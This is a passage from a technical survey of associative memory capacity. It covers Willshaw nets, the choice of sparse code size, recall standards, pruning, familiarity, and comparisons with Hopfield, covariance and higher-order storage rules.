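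### Uneven use and correlated patterns

The formulas apply to patterns that use all units equally often and overlap only by chance. Real-world patterns use some units more often than others and overlap more than chance would predict.

Uneven use of the units lowers capacity. If half of the 1,000 units never came on, the capacity would be that of a 500-unit net, 0.693 × 50² or about 1,700 pairs, which is a quarter of the original. Milder unevenness also causes recall errors. When half of the net's connections are on, a unit that takes part in twice the average number of patterns has 75% of its connections on. It then comes on by mistake about once in 17 recalls, compared with once in 1,000 for a unit of average usage.

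Graham and Willshaw showed that a net can correct for usage if it keeps a record of it. They studied recall from noisy cues, in which 40% of the active input units did not belong to the stored pattern. Correct units then lose some of their input, and a wrong unit with high usage can get a larger total. The net divides each output unit's total by the number of active inputs connected to it, which gives the fraction d of those connections that are on. For a wrong unit with usage r, the fraction that are off, 1 − d, is close to (1 − k/n)^r, where k and n refer to the input side. Taking the r-th root removes the dependence on r, so all wrong units get about the same score whatever their usage, and the net then picks the units with the highest scores. On a net with 48,000 inputs and 6,144 outputs, this stored three to nearly four times as many patterns as picking the largest raw totals, as long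 as each output unit had connections from more than a tenth of the inputs. The net also needs storage for the usage figures.

Willshaw found that the limit falls from 0.69 bits per connection to 0.53 when each unit turns on independently, so that a pattern has k active units only on average. Patterns that happen to have few active units make weak cues, and they produce most of the errors. A top-k layer avoids this loss because it fixes the number of active units at k. Theorists still use the version with a varying number. *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) analyses Willshaw's model with log n active units on average.

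Correlated input patterns cause a different kind of error, in which a cue for one pattern also activates output units of another. Suppose two stored input patterns share nine of their ten units, and half of the net's connections are on. A cue for the first pattern activates nine input units of the second, so each output unit of the second pattern is certain to have nine of its ten connections to the cue switched on. The tenth is on with probability one half, so about five of the second pattern's ten output units come on by mistake. Independent patterns would produce one spurious unit in the entire layer.

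A stored pattern that shares b units with the cue activates each of its output units with probability p^(k−b). A pattern with an overlap of five adds about 0.3 spurious units on average, and ten such patterns would add about three. The derivation can ignore this effect because random patterns in this setting share only 0.1 units on average, but patterns for similar inputs, such as two photographs of shirts or two sentences about the weather, can overlap much more.

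One way to store correlated patterns is to change the memory. *Full solution for the storage of correlated memories in an autoassociative memory* (2007) modifies a simple binary network to hold such patterns and applies the network to feature norms, which are lists of the properties people name when asked about everyday things. The other way is to recode the patterns before storing them.

### Learning codes that a Willshaw net can store

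Sacouto and Wichert took the second route with two sets of 70,000 small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits (MNIST) and one of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The raw images make bad patterns for a Willshaw net because too many pixels are on and some are on far more often than others.

Their encoder divides its units into groups. Each group receives one randomly chosen patch of the image, and each unit in the group holds a prototype of what that patch might look like. The unit whose prototype is closest to the patch switches on, and its prototype moves a little closer to that patch. The result is a block code, with one active unit per group.

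Without correction, a few units win most of the time in such a competition. The encoder therefore adds a bias against frequent winners, an idea from DeSieno that works much like the boosting in Ahmad and Scheinkman's classifiers. Each group receives only a patch of the image, so similar images, which agree on many patches, share many active units. If every group received the whole image, the groups would learn nearly the same prototypes.

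Sacouto and Wichert trained many versions of the competitive encoder with randomly chosen settings and compared them with deep autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input through a narrow or sparse middle layer. The competitive encoder came much closer to using its units equally, even though the autoencoders were penalized for units that fired too often or too rarely. It nearly matched random codes, which are ideal in this respect. Classical sparse coding, which represents each image as a weighted sum of a few learned components, also did fairly well.

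The difference showed when the researchers stored the codes in a memory. They paired each 1,024-unit code with itself, then gave the net part of the code and let it fill in the rest. With classical sparse codes, the share of recalled units that were correct fell quickly as the net filled. With the competitive codes, it remained high even when the net held about eight times as many patterns as it had units. Their rule for the number of active units, log₂(n/4), gives eight at this width. For random codes with eight active units, the formulas predict a load of 39% at 8,000 patterns and 0.6 spurious units per recall from a full cue. So the learned codes stayed within the range where the theory predicts good recall.

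Pairing each image's code with the code of a different image was harder, and classical sparse codes failed completely. Competitive codes performed almost as well as random ones, and the gap was even smaller on the clothing images. Some units were still on more often than others, and this produced spurious units when the memory was very full, as the usage formula predicts.

Each of the 8,000 stored codes turns on eight of 1,024 units, so a unit is active in about 63 stored images on average. Yet each unit stands for only one prototype of one image patch, and Sacouto and Wichert treat that prototype as a learned feature.

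## Choosing k and the standard of recall: Palm's analysis and finite networks

A half-full net with log₂ n active units is the best design if each recall may include one spurious unit. The number of patterns a net can hold falls with a stricter standard and rises with a looser one, and the best value of k also depends on the standard we choose. The limit of 0.69 bits per connection applies only to nets far larger than anyone builds.

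### Counting the bits that come back

Palm (1980), in *On associative memory*, measured a memory by the information retrieved from it minus the information lost to errors, without setting a fixed limit on errors. He chose the pattern sizes that maximized this difference.

Identifying one 10-of-1,000 pattern takes about 78 bits. If recall turns on the ten correct units and one wrong one, a reader who knows that the pattern has ten units still has eleven possibilities to choose from, so log₂ 11, or 3.5 bits, are missing. Two wrong units leave 66 possibilities, or 6 bits. With one wrong unit per recall on average, the mean loss is about 3 bits. Recall therefore recovers about 75 bits for each of the net's 6,931 pairs, or about 520,000 bits from a million connections.

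Palm's totals are higher. He calculated that a 100 × 100 matrix of on/off connections can store more than 6,500 bits and a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix more than 688,000, which is within 1% of the ln 2 limit.

One way to get so close is to make the output patterns very small. Each pair switches on k connections for every active output unit, and a unit conveys more bits when fewer units are active with it. Each unit of a ten-unit pattern conveys 7.8 bits, while a single active unit conveys 10 bits. With ten input units and one output unit per pair, the net holds 69,315 pairs and returns about 635,000 bits, still with about one spurious unit per recall.

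Cutting the input pattern to two units raises the total to about 692,000 bits, spread over 347,000 pairs. But each recall then turns on about 250 wrong units along with the right one, which narrows the answer to a quarter of the layer and gives two bits of information. A memory can therefore come very close to the theoretical limit even when each answer is nearly useless on its own.

### Why the best k grows like log n

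At half load, each wrong unit comes on with probability 1/2ᵏ. Doubling n doubles the number of wrong units, and adding one active unit per pattern halves the chance that each of them comes on. So k has to grow by one each time n doubles. It is about 10 for a thousand units, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. Using more active units than this wastes connections on unnecessary protection against errors.

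The table shows how much capacity is lost with other choices of k when n = 1,000 and the standard is one spurious unit per recall. The figures are calculated as if a unit's connections were independent, which makes the larger values of k look better than they are.

| Active units, k | Load at capacity | Patterns | Patterns per unit | Bits returned per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 8,000 | 16 | 0.14 |
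| 4 | 18% | 12,300 | 49 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 50% | 6,900 | 69 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 71% | 3,100 | 62 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 90% | 560 | 36 | 0.19 |

The number of patterns is highest at four active units, but those patterns are small and carry few bits. Information peaks close to log₂ n, and so does unit reuse. Substituting k = ln n / ln(1/p) into r = Mk/n gives

r = n · ln(1/p) · ln(1/(1 − p)) / ln n.

Apart from constants, this is the formula for bits per connection. If each connection holds i bits, a unit with n incoming connections can hold i·n bits and uses about log₂ n of them for each pattern it is active in, so r = i·n/log₂ n. At a fixed load, sparser codes reuse each unit more, but with fewer than log₂ n active units, meeting the recall standard requires a lower load, which reduces reuse.

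The peak is broad. Dubreuil and colleagues found that in very large nets, capacity stays above half its maximum for any k between 0.4 and 10 times ln n, which at n = 1,000 would mean between 3 and 69 active units. But a net of that size has less capacity at the dense end than their formula predicts. With 64 active units, the formula gives 0.36 bits per connection, compared with 0.19 in the table. The formula is too high because it counts k·log₂ n bits per pattern, or 638, while a 64-of-1,000 pattern carries only 339.

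### Stricter standards of recall

One spurious unit in ten may be harmless if a later stage cleans up the output, and fatal if the output is an address. With 10 of 1,000 units active, the same net has these capacities:

| Standard | Patterns, simple formula | Allowing for uneven use of units |
|---|---|---|
| One spurious unit per recall on average | 6,900 | 6,650 |
| A given pattern comes back exactly 99% of the time | 3,800 | 3,500 |
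| About one error in recalling the entire set once | 2,600 | 2,300 |

In the second row, the expected number of spurious units must fall from 1 to 0.01. Each wrong unit has a p¹⁰ chance of error, so a hundredfold reduction requires lowering the load only from 50% to 32%. Reuse falls in proportion to the number of patterns, from 69 per unit to 38 and then to 26.

In very large nets, requiring exact recall of all M patterns cuts the capacity limit to a third. Exact recall of one pattern requires n wrong units to stay silent, so exact recall of all M requires about M·n silent units. Since M is close to n², apart from logarithms, M·n is about n³, and the number of active units, k, must be log₂ n³, or 3 log₂ n. Tripling k divides the number of patterns by nine, but each pattern carries three times as many bits, so the limit falls from ln 2 to ln 2 / 3, or 0.23 bits per connection. Dubreuil and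 colleagues credit this result to Knoblauch, Palm and Sommer (2010). *Memory Capacities for Synaptic and Structural Plasticity*, their 2010 paper, argues that the usual measures bias comparisons between memory models, and its own analysis of the Willshaw net holds the quality of recall fixed.

The best k therefore depends on the standard of recall as well as on n. If the net must recall the whole set exactly, raising k from 10 to 16 cuts the number of patterns it can store to about 2,000 but increases the total information recalled by about 15%, according to the simple formula.

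A common standard scales the number of allowed errors with the size of the pattern. Knoblauch and Sommer (2016), in *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex*, define output noise as the number of units in the wrong state divided by the number that should be on. A noise level of 10% allows one wrong unit when k = 10 and about six when k = 64. For the 64-of-1,024 net, the extra allowance raises capacity only from about 580 patterns to 660, because errors increase quickly at a load of 90%.

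### How far finite nets fall short

Dubreuil and colleagues calculated the chance that every unit of their feedback net stays as it is when the net starts from a stored pattern. Each unit adds up its connections from the k active units and switches on if at least a fraction θ of them are on. For a unit outside the pattern, each connection is on with probability p, the load. The chance that its total reaches the threshold is then roughly e^(−kΦ), where

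Φ = θ ln(θ/p) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − p)).

There are about n such units, so keeping them all silent takes at least ln n / Φ active units. The units inside the pattern must also stay on, so the threshold has to lie below p₊, the higher probability that their connections are on.

In a Willshaw net, p₊ = 1, so the threshold can be θ = 1 and Φ becomes ln(1/p). This gives the formula for bits per connection derived earlier, with its maximum of ln 2. The method also covers nets that forget. In one such net, storing a pattern switches on the connections between its active units and, with some probability, switches off connections that have an active unit at only one end. The net never fills up, but old patterns fade. At the best settings it holds 0.083 bits per connection, about 12% of the Willshaw limit. The oldest pattern it can still recall has 72% of its connections on, compared with 28%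 for connections in general.

Finite size reduces the capacity of this forgetting net. Dubreuil and colleagues calculated that nets of 10,000 to 1,000,000 units reach only 20% to 40% of the capacity given by the formula for infinite nets, and simulations of 10,000 and 50,000 units agreed with their finite-size calculations. The main correction shrinks as ln ln n / ln n, which is 0.28 for a thousand units, 0.19 for a million and still 0.02 for 10¹⁰⁰. A net of 10,000 units stores at most 7,800 patterns, with about 15 units active in each, while the infinite-size formula gives 70,000.

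Part of that shortfall does not apply to a top-k layer, because the patterns in this calculation have k active units only on average. Fixing the number at k roughly doubles the capacity. The ln ln n correction also does not affect a Willshaw net with a clean cue, because it arises when units in the pattern miss the threshold, which cannot happen when p₊ = 1. Dubreuil and colleagues define the capacity of a finite net as the number of patterns at which a given one has an even chance of exact recall. By that definition, the simple formula gives about 6,600 patterns for the 10-of-1,000 Willshaw net, or about three-quarters of the ln 2 limit in bits.

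Forgetting reduces capacity less if training repeats each pattern many times and changes the connections a little each time. When strengthening and weakening are balanced, the same 10,000 units can store 70,000 patterns with ten active units each. But learning from varied examples lowers capacity again. If the examples of a pattern share only 80% of their active units with it, the limit for very large nets falls from 0.69 to 0.12 bits per connection.

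These results are consistent with Palm's 688,000 bits. His total counts every bit that helps narrow down an answer, however many wrong units are also retrieved, and it assumes that each cue is complete, that the network retrieves the cue's partner, and that it never forgets. Dubreuil and colleagues count only patterns that the network reproduces exactly, and their lowest figures are for networks that keep learning.

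Finite size reduces capacity by a smaller fraction when codes are denser. In the forgetting network of 10,000 units, capacity is 3% of the infinite-size value when five units are active and 21% when a hundred are. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021) similarly finds that networks with Hebbian learning rules approach the optimal capacity extremely slowly as the coding level falls. Formulas for the sparse limit are therefore a poor guide to the absolute capacity of a layer with a few thousand units, although they show roughly which k to choose.

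### Faulty cues

So far the cue has been perfect. At capacity, a Willshaw net tolerates almost no error in the cue. If one unit is missing from the cue in the 10-of-1,000 net at half load, the threshold must drop to nine, and about two wrong units come on instead of one. If half of the cue is missing, 31 come on.

A wrong unit in the cue does more damage than a missing one. If one of the ten cue units does not belong, correct units are certain of only nine active connections, so the threshold again has to be nine. About eleven wrong units reach it, because at least nine of their ten connections are on. Keeping only the ten units with the largest totals does not recover the pattern, because about half of the correct units have a total of ten and the rest tie at nine with about ten wrong units. On average, about 64% of the units kept are correct, compared with 90% of those in the cue. Dubreuil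 and colleagues describe such patterns as having vanishing basins of attraction, which means that the net no longer pulls a slightly wrong state back to the stored one. In a Willshaw net this happens to every pattern at once, whereas in the forgetting net it affects only the oldest ones.

A net must store fewer patterns if it is to complete partial cues. With k = 10 and half of each cue missing, the limit at one spurious unit falls from 6,900 patterns to about 2,900. Gripon and colleagues proved a sharp version of this tradeoff for large nets with about ln n active units. They write the number of patterns as M = α(n/ln n)². If a fraction ρ of the cue's active units is missing, the critical value is

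α = −ln(1 − e^(−1/(1−ρ))).

As n grows, the chance that the net recovers a given pattern exactly in one step approaches one below this value and zero above it. The threshold is 0.46 for a complete cue, 0.31 for a cue with a quarter missing, and 0.15 for a cue with half missing.

With a complete cue, the proof confirms the older, less rigorous calculation. A net with ln n active units reaches its limit at a load of 1/e, or 37%, where the information formula gives 0.66 bits per connection, close to the maximum of 0.69. Reaching that maximum needs a slightly larger k. The theorem assumes that units switch on independently, so the number of active units varies a little. Gripon and colleagues expect the same result when exactly k units are active but did not prove it.

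### Missing connections

Real brains also lack most of the possible connections. Knoblauch and Sommer put the chance that two nearby cortical neurons are connected at about 10%. The same cue therefore sends different numbers of signals to different output units, so their raw totals are hard to compare unless the net normalises each total by the number of active inputs that reach the unit, as in the usage correction.

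Graham and Willshaw calculated how partial wiring affects the capacity of their net, which had 48,000 inputs, with 1,440 active in each pattern, and 6,144 outputs, with 180 active. With all the connections present and clean cues, it held 5,122 patterns before an average recall contained one error, or only 0.039 bits per connection. With 1% of the connections and normalised totals, it held 694 patterns, nearly 14% as many, or 0.53 bits per connection.

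The reason is that 1,440 active inputs are far more than the output units need. Picking out one of 6,144 units takes about log₂ 6,144, or 12.6, active connections. Graham and Willshaw derive the rule that the fraction of connections present times the number of active inputs should equal the logarithm of the number of output units, which here gives a fraction of 0.87%. With 1% of connections present, each output unit receives about 14 active inputs. The number of active inputs each unit receives therefore has to be of order log n, and in a fully connected network that number is k.

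Noise reduces these gains. When 40% of the active cue units were wrong, the fully wired net's efficiency with plain winner-take-all recall fell from 0.039 to 0.008 bits per connection. Correcting for both input activity and unit usage gave a peak efficiency of 0.057, at 10% wiring, where the net held 741 patterns. Plain recall peaked at 0.020, with 183 patterns. Graham and Willshaw note that if each correction needs an extra bit of storage per connection, all the methods have about the same peak efficiency, though the corrected net still holds four times as many patterns. In *Capacity and information efficiency of the associative net* (1997), they extended the calculations to nets the size of CA3, a region of the rat hippocampus.

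### Removing connections that do nothing

In the nets of Graham and Willshaw, connections are missing at random. A net can do better if it learns with all its connections and then discards those that are still off. These add nothing to any total, so removing them doesn't change recall. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example in which 28 of 49 connections remain and the net works exactly as before.

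How much pruning saves depends on the load, and hence on k. When k grows like log n, the load at capacity stays constant, for example at one half, in which case pruning removes half of the connections. When k stays fixed while n grows, the load at capacity falls towards zero, so nearly all connections are off, and each one that remains after pruning carries about (log₂ n)/k bits. Knoblauch, Palm and Sommer call this the ultra-sparse regime. With four of a million units active, the load at capacity is 3% and each remaining connection carries about five bits.

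A single on/off connection can store more than one bit because its position also carries information. A network of fixed design, however, has a connection at every possible position, whether it needs one there or not. This way of counting capacity suits brains, which form synapses at only some positions, better than matrices in a computer, which would need extra memory to list the positions.

When k grows faster than log n, for example as √n, the code is moderately sparse and the load rises towards one. Few connections are off, so removing them saves little. The net can instead discard the connections that are on and make the off ones inhibitory. In the original net, an output unit comes on when none of its connections to the cue is off. The inhibitory net applies the same rule, because a link from any active cue unit keeps the output unit off. With 64 of 1,024 units active and a load of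 90%, the inhibitory net needs a tenth of the connections and stores about 1.9 bits in each, rather than 0.19.

Pruning would have limited application to the brain if a network had to learn with every possible connection in place first, since no brain region is fully connected. Knoblauch and Sommer describe a way to avoid this requirement. A sparsely connected network repeatedly removes connections that are off and grows new ones at random positions, keeping those that a stored pattern needs. If the network replays its patterns often enough during this process, it can end up with the same wiring as one pruned from a full matrix.

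### Recognising a pattern without recalling it

Recognising a familiar pattern is much easier for a memory than reproducing it. *Binary Willshaw learning yields high synaptic capacity for long-term familiarity memory* (Sacramento and Wichert, 2012) analyses a Willshaw net that stores each pattern with itself. To test a pattern, the net counts how many connections among its k active units are on. All of them are on for a stored pattern, so a new pattern passes by mistake only if all of its connections happen to be on too. Connections are symmetric, which leaves about k²/2 to check. If each connection is on with probability p, the chance of a false alarm is about p^(k²/2), compared with p^k for a single wrong unit in recall. The net can therefore run at a much heavier load than it could for recall.

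For a false-alarm rate ε, the capacity is

M = −(n/k)² · ln(1 − ε^(2/k²)),

which approaches 2(n/k)² ln k as k grows. With 10 of 1,000 units active and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the net holds about 24,000 patterns, at a load of 91%. Each unit then takes part in about 240 of them. If the same net tried to recall one of these patterns, it would switch on nearly 400 wrong units. For 64 of 1,024 units, the familiarity limit is about 1,560 patterns, roughly three times the limit for recall.

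Gripon and colleagues derived the same expression by asking when a Willshaw net starts to accept patterns it never stored. If patterns have ln n active units on average, the critical number of stored patterns is 2(n/ln n)² ln ln n. Above that number, the net almost certainly accepts a random pattern as a stored one.

Judging familiarity handles more patterns than recall but yields less information. Each judgement gives at most one bit, so the 24,000 patterns amount to about 0.05 bits per connection, a tenth of the figure for recall. As nets grow, this figure falls towards zero unless k stays fixed. At a 1% error rate, a net of any width stores the most patterns, about 0.04n², with about five active units. Inhibitory links help here too, because under such a heavy load few connections are off, and the inhibitory version keeps only those. With 1,000 of 1,000,000 units active, Sacramento and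 Wichert calculate 0.000024 bits per connection for the full net and 2.6 bits per connection kept for the inhibitory version.

The 1% false-alarm rate holds for new patterns drawn at random. If a new pattern shares nine of its ten units with a stored one, only the nine connections between its remaining unit and the shared units are uncertain. At a load of 91%, the chance that all nine are on is about 44%, and the net then wrongly classifies the new pattern as stored.

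## Whether a different storage rule raises the limit

Each connection in a Willshaw net is either on or off, so a connection that ten patterns use looks the same as one that a single pattern uses. If sparse codes do well only because of this, graded connections, which can take any strength, would remove their advantage. A better storage rule might also store far more patterns. Physicists studied both possibilities in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly by modifying the Hopfield net.

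### Dense patterns in a Hopfield net

In a Hopfield net every unit is +1 or −1, and in a random pattern about half the units have each value. To store a pattern, the net adds 1 to a connection if its two units agree and subtracts 1 if they differ. To test recall, we set the units to a stored pattern and let each take the sign of its total input. The pattern itself contributes n to that total, in the right direction. Each of the other M patterns contributes a sum of n random signs, so together they produce noise with a standard deviation of √(Mn). The noise outweighs the signal with a probability of roughly e^(−n/2M). For all n units to stay right, n · e^(−n/2M) must be about 1 or less, which gives

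M = n / (2 ln n).

For 1,000 units, this limit is 72 patterns. If a small share of wrong units is acceptable, the limit is about 0.14n, or 140 patterns. Peretto and Niez, in *Long Term Memory Storage Capacity of Multiconnected Neural Networks*, used the same kind of argument and required a 50% chance that a whole pattern is stable. Their formula gives 46 patterns for 400 units.

A Willshaw net with the same million connections holds about 6,900 patterns of ten active units. Each dense pattern carries 1,000 bits and each sparse one only 78, so it is fairer to compare bits per connection. The Hopfield net stores at most 0.14 bits per connection and the Willshaw net 0.52.

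### Subtracting the average activity

Hopfield's rule, unmodified, breaks down on sparse patterns. When only 1% of units are active, any two patterns agree on about 98% of the units, because nearly all units are inactive in both. The contributions of other patterns then add up instead of cancelling. According to *Information storage in neural networks with low levels of activity*, the network can retrieve fewer than 1 + 1/a² patterns, where (1 + a)/2 is the fraction of active units. At 1% activity, that is at most two patterns.

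The remedy is to subtract the average activity first. With units that are 1 or 0 and a coding level of f, the connection between units i and j becomes

wᵢⱼ = Σ (ξᵢ − f)(ξⱼ − f),

where ξᵢ is the state of unit i in a stored pattern and the sum runs over all stored patterns. Theorists call this the covariance rule. At a coding level of 1%, a pattern adds 0.98 to a connection between two active units and subtracts about 0.01 if only one of them is active. If both are inactive it adds 0.0001. Over many random patterns these changes average to zero.

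The signal-to-noise argument now goes as follows. We switch on the k units of a stored pattern. The pattern itself contributes about k to the total of each correct unit and almost nothing to the others. Every other stored pattern adds a random amount with a variance of about kf², so M of them produce noise with a standard deviation of f√(Mk). A wrong unit reaches a total of k with a probability of roughly e^(−n/2fM). There are about n wrong units, and if fewer of them than the fn correct ones are to come on, this probability must be below f. That gives

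M = n / (2f ln(1/f)),

the capacity that Tsodyks and Feigel'man found. Sparse codes help because the noise shrinks faster than the signal. If f is halved, the signal is halved too, but the variance of the noise falls eightfold. One factor of two comes from the smaller cue, and the other two come from the smaller chance that another pattern includes a given unit at either end of a connection.

If about ln n units are active, M is of the order of n²/(ln n)², the same as for the Willshaw net. Amari (1989) studied this regime in *Characteristics of Sparsely Encoded Associative Memory* and found that a net can correct errors in its cues over a useful range only if some mechanism controls the total activity, as the top-k rule does in a top-k layer.

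The advantage of sparse codes does not depend on the covariance rule either. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, found that sparse coding increases the number of associations a net can store under several learning rules. *A Theory of Capacity and Sparse Neural Encoding* (2021) proves that networks can store arbitrary sparse targets with local rules, which use only information available at the connection, and that even the simple Hebbian rule is enough.

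For 1,000 units and a coding level of 1%, the formula gives about 10,900 patterns. This is too high because the formula sets the threshold at the full signal, k, and noise would push about half of the correct units below that. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* puts the best threshold at only about 0.6k when 2% of units are active. Capacity is proportional to the square of the threshold, so it falls to a little over a third of the formula's value. Counting accidental overlaps directly for 10 active units out of 1,000 gives roughly 3,000 patterns at one wrong unit per recall.

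With a clean cue, a net with graded connections stores fewer than half as many of these patterns as the Willshaw net, whose connections are on or off. In the graded net, a connection that three other patterns use adds three times as much to a wrong unit's total as a connection that one pattern uses, whereas in the Willshaw net both add the same amount.

### The best that any connections could do

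Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns a net could hold if its connections were the best possible ones, however they were found. For a unit with n incoming connections, each stored pattern adds one condition. When the other units are in their states for that pattern, the unit's total input must be above the threshold if it belongs to the pattern and below it otherwise. Every possible set of n connection strengths is a point in an n-dimensional space, and each condition excludes some of the points. Gardner calculated how much of the space remains after M random patterns. The capacity is the value of M at which none remains.

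For dense patterns and graded connections, the limit is 2n patterns. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) calls this a rather simple case, where good algorithms can reach the limit, and shows that its method can also count the networks that make a given number of errors. Since a dense pattern has one bit per unit, 2n patterns amount to 2 bits per connection, about fourteen times what Hopfield's rule achieves.

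For sparse patterns, Gardner's limit approaches n / (2f ln(1/f)) as f goes to zero, which is exactly the capacity of the covariance rule. A sparse pattern carries about nf log₂(1/f) bits. Multiplying by M and dividing by the n² connections leaves

1 / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits per connection.

In this limit, no other way of setting graded connections between pairs of units can improve on the simple rule. At realistic coding levels, another rule could still do better. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* finds that at a coding level of 1%, the covariance rule reaches only about a third of the bound.

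### A bound that the Willshaw net seemed to break

Gardner's method also works for connections that can only be 0 or 1. For sparse patterns it gives a limit of about 0.29 bits per connection. Yet the Willshaw net, which has such connections, reaches 0.69 bits, which would be impossible if 0.29 were a bound on all designs.

In 1991, Nadal traced this contradiction to two differences between the calculations' assumptions. One is the standard of recall. Gardner's calculation requires every stored pattern to be recalled perfectly, whereas the figure of 0.69 requires only that a given pattern be recalled correctly or with few errors. Dubreuil and colleagues agree with Nadal and point out that the Willshaw net drops to 0.23 under the stricter standard, which is below the bound.

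The other difference is the choice of random patterns. In the calculation that gave 0.29, each unit is active independently of the others, so some patterns have more active units than others. The Willshaw figure assumes exactly k active units in each pattern, which avoids the weak cues that come from patterns with few active units. Nadal found that the Willshaw net stores much more information when the number of active units is fixed, and he argued that the same probably holds at any activity level and under any learning rule.

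Brunel (1994), in *Storage capacity of neural networks*, then repeated the bound calculation with the number of active units fixed. The capacity rose at every coding level, and simulations that searched exhaustively for the best connections supported the result. In the sparse limit, the bound for on/off connections rises from 0.29 to 0.45 bits. With the same patterns and standard of recall, the Willshaw net stores 0.23 bits, about half of this bound.

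The covariance rule suggests the same figure if we keep only the sign of each connection after storing the patterns. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* gives the capacity of this clipped net as n / (πf ln(1/f)) in the sparse limit, or 0.46 bits per connection, only 1.57 times less than with graded connections. The study concludes that no rule for two-valued connections can do better. The clipped net is equivalent to a net of on/off connections plus an inhibition proportional to the total activity. This inhibition probably cancels most of the effect of varying pattern size, which would explain why the result matches 0.45 rather than 0.29 even though the study's patterns vary in size. Patterns in a top-k layer don't vary in size, so the higher bound is the relevant one for it.

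### Learning that never stops

The calculations so far are for a net that stores a fixed set of patterns and then stops. The forgetting net described earlier also switches connections off as new patterns arrive, following a rule that Amit and Fusi proposed.

After many patterns, switching on and switching off balance. If switching off is 2.57 times as strong as switching on, which Dubreuil and colleagues found to be the best ratio, 1/(1 + 2.57) or 28% of the connections are on at any time. At the best settings a new pattern switches on all the connections between its own units. Later patterns then erode this advantage. After t more patterns, the fraction still on is

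0.28 + 0.72 · e^(−tf²/0.28).

The net can recall a pattern until tf² reaches about 0.14, when the fraction has fallen to 72%. It therefore retains the latest 0.14(n/k)² patterns, about a fifth of the Willshaw net's 0.69(n/k)². It also needs about 1.7 times as many active units per pattern, because the gap between 72% and 28% is harder to detect than the gap between 100% and 50%. Together, these losses explain why the net stores only 0.083 bits per connection. It uses some of its capacity to store recent patterns more strongly than recall requires.

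Graded connections show a similar loss, with a Hopfield net falling from about 0.14 to 0.05 bits per connection when it has to keep learning. For dense patterns, the loss is far worse with on/off connections because the number of patterns the net can store grows only as √n. Sparse coding keeps the information per connection from falling to zero as the net grows.

### Connections among three or more units

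A different way to raise the limit is to let one connection join more than two units. Peretto and Niez analysed this for dense patterns. With connections among three units, their net of 400 units holds about 6,100 patterns, compared with 46 for pairwise connections. But it has 64 million connections instead of 160,000, so each connection stores only a third as many bits. They concluded that the number of stored bits is proportional to the number of connections, and that the number of bits per connection falls as each connection joins more units.

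Löwe and Vermet (2026), in *On Associative Neural Networks for Sparse Patterns with Large Capacities*, combined such connections with sparse codes. In their version of the Willshaw net, a connection joins d units and is on if some stored pattern contains all of them. The number d is the interaction order, and the ordinary Willshaw net has d = 2. With about ln n active units per pattern and a fixed d, they proved that the net can store on the order of

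n^d / (ln n)^d

patterns. In terms of the coding level this is (1/f)^d. The same expression fits their block design, which has c units per block and a capacity of order c^d, since one unit in c is active. That design holds few patterns because they take c to be only about the logarithm of the number of blocks, which makes the codes dense.

If each connection in a net of 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs runs from a pair of input units to one output unit, the net has about 500 million connections. Storing one pair of patterns with ten active units each switches on 45 × 10 = 450 of them, and a wrong unit comes on only if all 45 of its connections to the cue are on. At one spurious unit per recall, up to 86% of the connections can be on, which allows about 2.2 million patterns. The net has 500 times as many connections as the ordinary Willshaw net but holds only about 310 times as many patterns,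 so it stores fewer patterns per connection.

Information per connection depends on load as it does in the ordinary Willshaw net, peaking at half load. This net needs only about five active units at half load, because five units form ten pairs. With ten active units, it stores about 0.33 bits per connection.

Löwe and Vermet also let the order grow with the network, as d = κ ln n with κ between 0 and 1. The number of patterns then grows faster than any fixed power of n. Apart from smaller factors, it is the number of possible patterns with ln n active units, raised to the power κ. The number of connections grows at least as fast. A net of order five needs a connection for every set of five units, and a thousand units form about 8 trillion such sets. Löwe and Vermet prove that a given stored pattern, presented exactly, stays unchanged with probability approaching one. They do not prove that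 all patterns stay unchanged at once, or that the net can repair a damaged cue.

Some related models for dense patterns store exponentially many, and Löwe and Vermet note a close relation between one of them and the attention mechanism in Transformers. A computer can run such a model without building its connections by keeping a list of the patterns, comparing the current state with each entry and combining the best matches. But each entry then works like a hidden unit dedicated to one pattern, so the memory required grows in proportion to the number of patterns, as it does in McClelland's net with one hidden unit per pair.

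### Bits per connection and patterns per unit

These are the limits for very large nets with connections between two units:

| Storage rule | Patterns and standard of recall | Bits per connection |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield's rule | dense, a few wrong units allowed | 0.14 |
| Best graded connections | dense, all patterns exact | 2 |
| Covariance rule | sparse | 0.72 |
| Covariance rule, signs only | sparse | 0.46 |
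| Willshaw net | sparse, a given pattern exact | 0.69 |
| Willshaw net | sparse, all patterns exact | 0.23 |
| Best on/off connections | sparse, k fixed, all patterns exact | 0.45 |
| Amit–Fusi rule | sparse, learning never stops | 0.083 |

The sparse rows differ by a factor of nine at most, and much of that difference comes from the standard of recall and the need to forget. The number of patterns varies far more, because each pattern uses only as many of a unit's bits as it takes to specify whether the unit is on. That is one bit for a dense pattern, but about 0.07 to 0.08 at a coding level of 1%, where the unit is nearly always off. Lowering the coding level therefore multiplies the number of patterns without changing the information stored.

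*Full solution for the storage of correlated memories in an autoassociative memory* expresses the same relation in terms of the number of connections a unit needs, which is proportional to the number of patterns times the information in each. This holds for any distribution of patterns, including correlated ones, if the learning rule weakens connections from units active in many patterns. Treves and Rolls (1991) compared a range of learning rules and architectures, including units with graded firing rates, and also found that the number of patterns per connection grows roughly as 1/(f ln(1/f)), while the information per connection depends only weakly on sparseness.

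The earlier estimate of unit reuse applies to all these rules. With log₂(1/f) in place of log₂ n, it becomes

r = i·n / log₂(1/f)

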